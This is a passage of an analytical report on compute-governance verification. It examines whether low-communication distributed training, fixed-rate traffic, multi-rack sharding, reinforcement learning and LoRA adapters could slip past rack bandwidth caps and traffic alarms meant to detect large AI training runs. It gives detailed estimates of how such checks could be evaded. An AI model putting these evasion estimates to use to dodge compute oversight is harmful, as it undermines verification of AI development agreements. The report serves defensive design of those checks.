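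*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained independently for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then synchronized for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

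Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models of similar size that other teams had trained in ordinary clusters. The scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in trillions of tokens | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
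| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The models differ in training text and recipe as well as in how the chips communicated, so the table can't isolate how much infrequent synchronization hurts model quality. It does show that the method can produce a competent model at this scale, which the short 107-billion-parameter test could not show.

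The reported compression, more than 146 times, overstates how much traffic an operator would save in the example. Each participant sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is 146 times less data than sending every number in 32 bits, but 73 times less than sending them in the 16 bits used in the example. Every participant also has to download the compressed differences of all the others, because different participants pick different positions. With 64 racks, each would receive 63 packages of 18 gigabytes, or 1.16 terabytes, only 2.3 times less than with an uncompressed all-reduce. At *H* = 500 the racks would receive 231 megabytes a second, and at the 30 steps that Lidin and colleagues used, almost 4 gigabytes a second.

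The traffic of the actual run was much lighter because the model was smaller and had fewer copies. By the same calculation, a participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded about 37, which averages 1.6 and 29 megabytes a second. This would fit easily under the looser cap and break the tighter one. (The published figures don't fit together perfectly. Downloading 37 gigabytes at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second takes ten minutes, not 70 seconds.)

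At six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, the run still used only about 5 × 10²³ operations, some 2,000 times fewer than the frontier run that Lucid Computing takes as its reference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, outsiders' ability to detect frontier runs physically could erode within a decade. The growth from 400 million to 72 billion parameters in under three years makes that warning credible for mid-sized models, but it is weaker evidence for the largest ones, which may not fit in a single group of chips.

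### The prototype's low-communication run

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on their two-server cluster to see whether it would evade their check. Each server trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 alone for 500 steps before averaging its changes with the other's.

Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes in a run that synchronized at every step to about 100 gigabytes. It had been a steady 2 gigabytes a second, but now it stopped between spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second. The spikes still triggered the alarm, which detects sustained bursts above 1 megabyte a second. Traffic fell only about 100-fold, although synchronizations fell 500-fold, so some of the remaining traffic may have had another source.

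A fixed rate would remove the spikes, but the run would still trigger this alarm. At 2 gigabytes a second, 10 terabytes take about 5,000 seconds. If the low-communication run took as long, spreading its 100 gigabytes evenly would produce a stream of 20 megabytes a second. Even without padding, which would add more traffic, that is 20 times the alarm's threshold and would reach the separate limit of 2 gigabytes an hour in less than two minutes.

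Under the looser cap, however, sending at a fixed rate could prevent a visible violation. The spikes exceed 125 megabytes a second, while a steady stream of 20 stays well below the cap. The comparison is rough, because the cap applies to a rack of 72 chips and each server in the prototype had two. A full rack would train such a small model much faster and would synchronize more often unless it used more text per step.

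An inspector would still have some evidence under the looser cap. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack serving only text needs at most 5 or 6 megabytes a second, so a rack that sends and receives 125 megabytes a second day and night would need an explanation, even if it never exceeds the cap. Power probes on single chips should still work, since the chips update parameters at every step. A building-wide meter might work less well, because racks that train independently can drift out of step.

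### Models that do not fit in one rack

The main reply to low-communication training is that it needs a lot of memory. The method assumes that each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model. Training a copy takes far more memory than serving it because the chips also store gradients and running averages for every parameter. Lucid Computing puts the total at 8 bytes per parameter with aggressive savings and 16 with conventional methods.

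Its design sizes each rack to serve a 6-trillion-parameter model and aims to prevent the training of a model ten times larger. Training a 60-trillion-parameter model takes 480 to 960 terabytes of memory per copy, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so one copy would spread over 36 to 71 racks. These racks would have to exchange activations through the capped uplinks at every step, and synchronizing the copies less often would not reduce that traffic.

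Lucid Computing estimates the slowdown in a case that favors the operator, where the racks also use the slower memory attached to their ordinary processors. One copy then fits in 16 racks. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, carrying about 32 kilobytes each time, or 1 megabyte in all. Without a cap, a rack would process 12,000 tokens a second, which needs almost 12 gigabytes a second, or 94 times the cap.

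The random router raises the slowdown to about 1,500 times, because only one rack in 16 holds the part of the model that a message needs. If the operator can compress the activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 370 times, which Lucid Computing rounds down to at least 350. At that speed, 10,000 racks would need about four years for the reference run.

Nobody has tested this estimate, which comes from the same AI-generated appendix as the cap. Two further techniques, unproven at this scale, would reduce the slowdown from 350 to about 140. If the operator could decide which racks sit behind which router, it could drop to about 25. The slowdown is also inversely proportional to the cap. If operators negotiated a cap of 2.9 gigabytes a second, enough for a rack of H200 chips to send the stored context of Ring-2.5-1T, the slowdown would fall from 350 to about 15.

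The memory argument doesn't apply to the example, because a model with 671 billion parameters needs between 5.4 and 10.7 terabytes, and a complete copy fits in one GB200 rack. The largest model that fits has roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters, or somewhat more counting the slower memory. Random routing should add little protection for models that fit in one rack, because every rack needs the same average and can use a message meant for any other rack.

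The appendix also gives an outdated figure for the largest public runs of this kind. It cites 10 billion parameters, but Covenant-72B is seven times that size. An operator might also train many rack-sized models and combine them. Lucid Computing writes that no published method of doing this matches the quality of training one large model, but it recommends watching for one that does.

Under a cap of 125 megabytes a second, memory limits protect an agreement that bans only models much larger than those a rack can serve. An agreement that also bans new models of the current size would need a tighter cap or other measurements.

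### Reinforcement learning and small adapters

Some kinds of training send little data between racks even without these methods. In reinforcement learning, the racks that generate text send back only text and scores, and occasionally need a fresh copy of the parameters. At one byte per parameter and 125 megabytes a second, a copy of the example's model takes about an hour and a half to arrive. On the network, this would look much like an operator loading a new version of a model, except that it would happen repeatedly. Under the tighter cap, each copy would take nearly eight days, which would slow this kind of training considerably.

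Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a similar reservation about LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. The racks then synchronize only the adapter. If the adapter had 1% as many numbers as the example's model, each rack would need 2.6 gigabytes a second to synchronize at every step, or about 5 megabytes a second to synchronize every 500 steps. The second figure is close to Lucid Computing's estimate of the traffic of an ordinary text service. A fixed rate would remove any remaining spikes.

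Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method. They say future work should find out whether reinforcement learning can get around the limits and still make a model significantly more capable, and whether adapters could replace full training from scratch.
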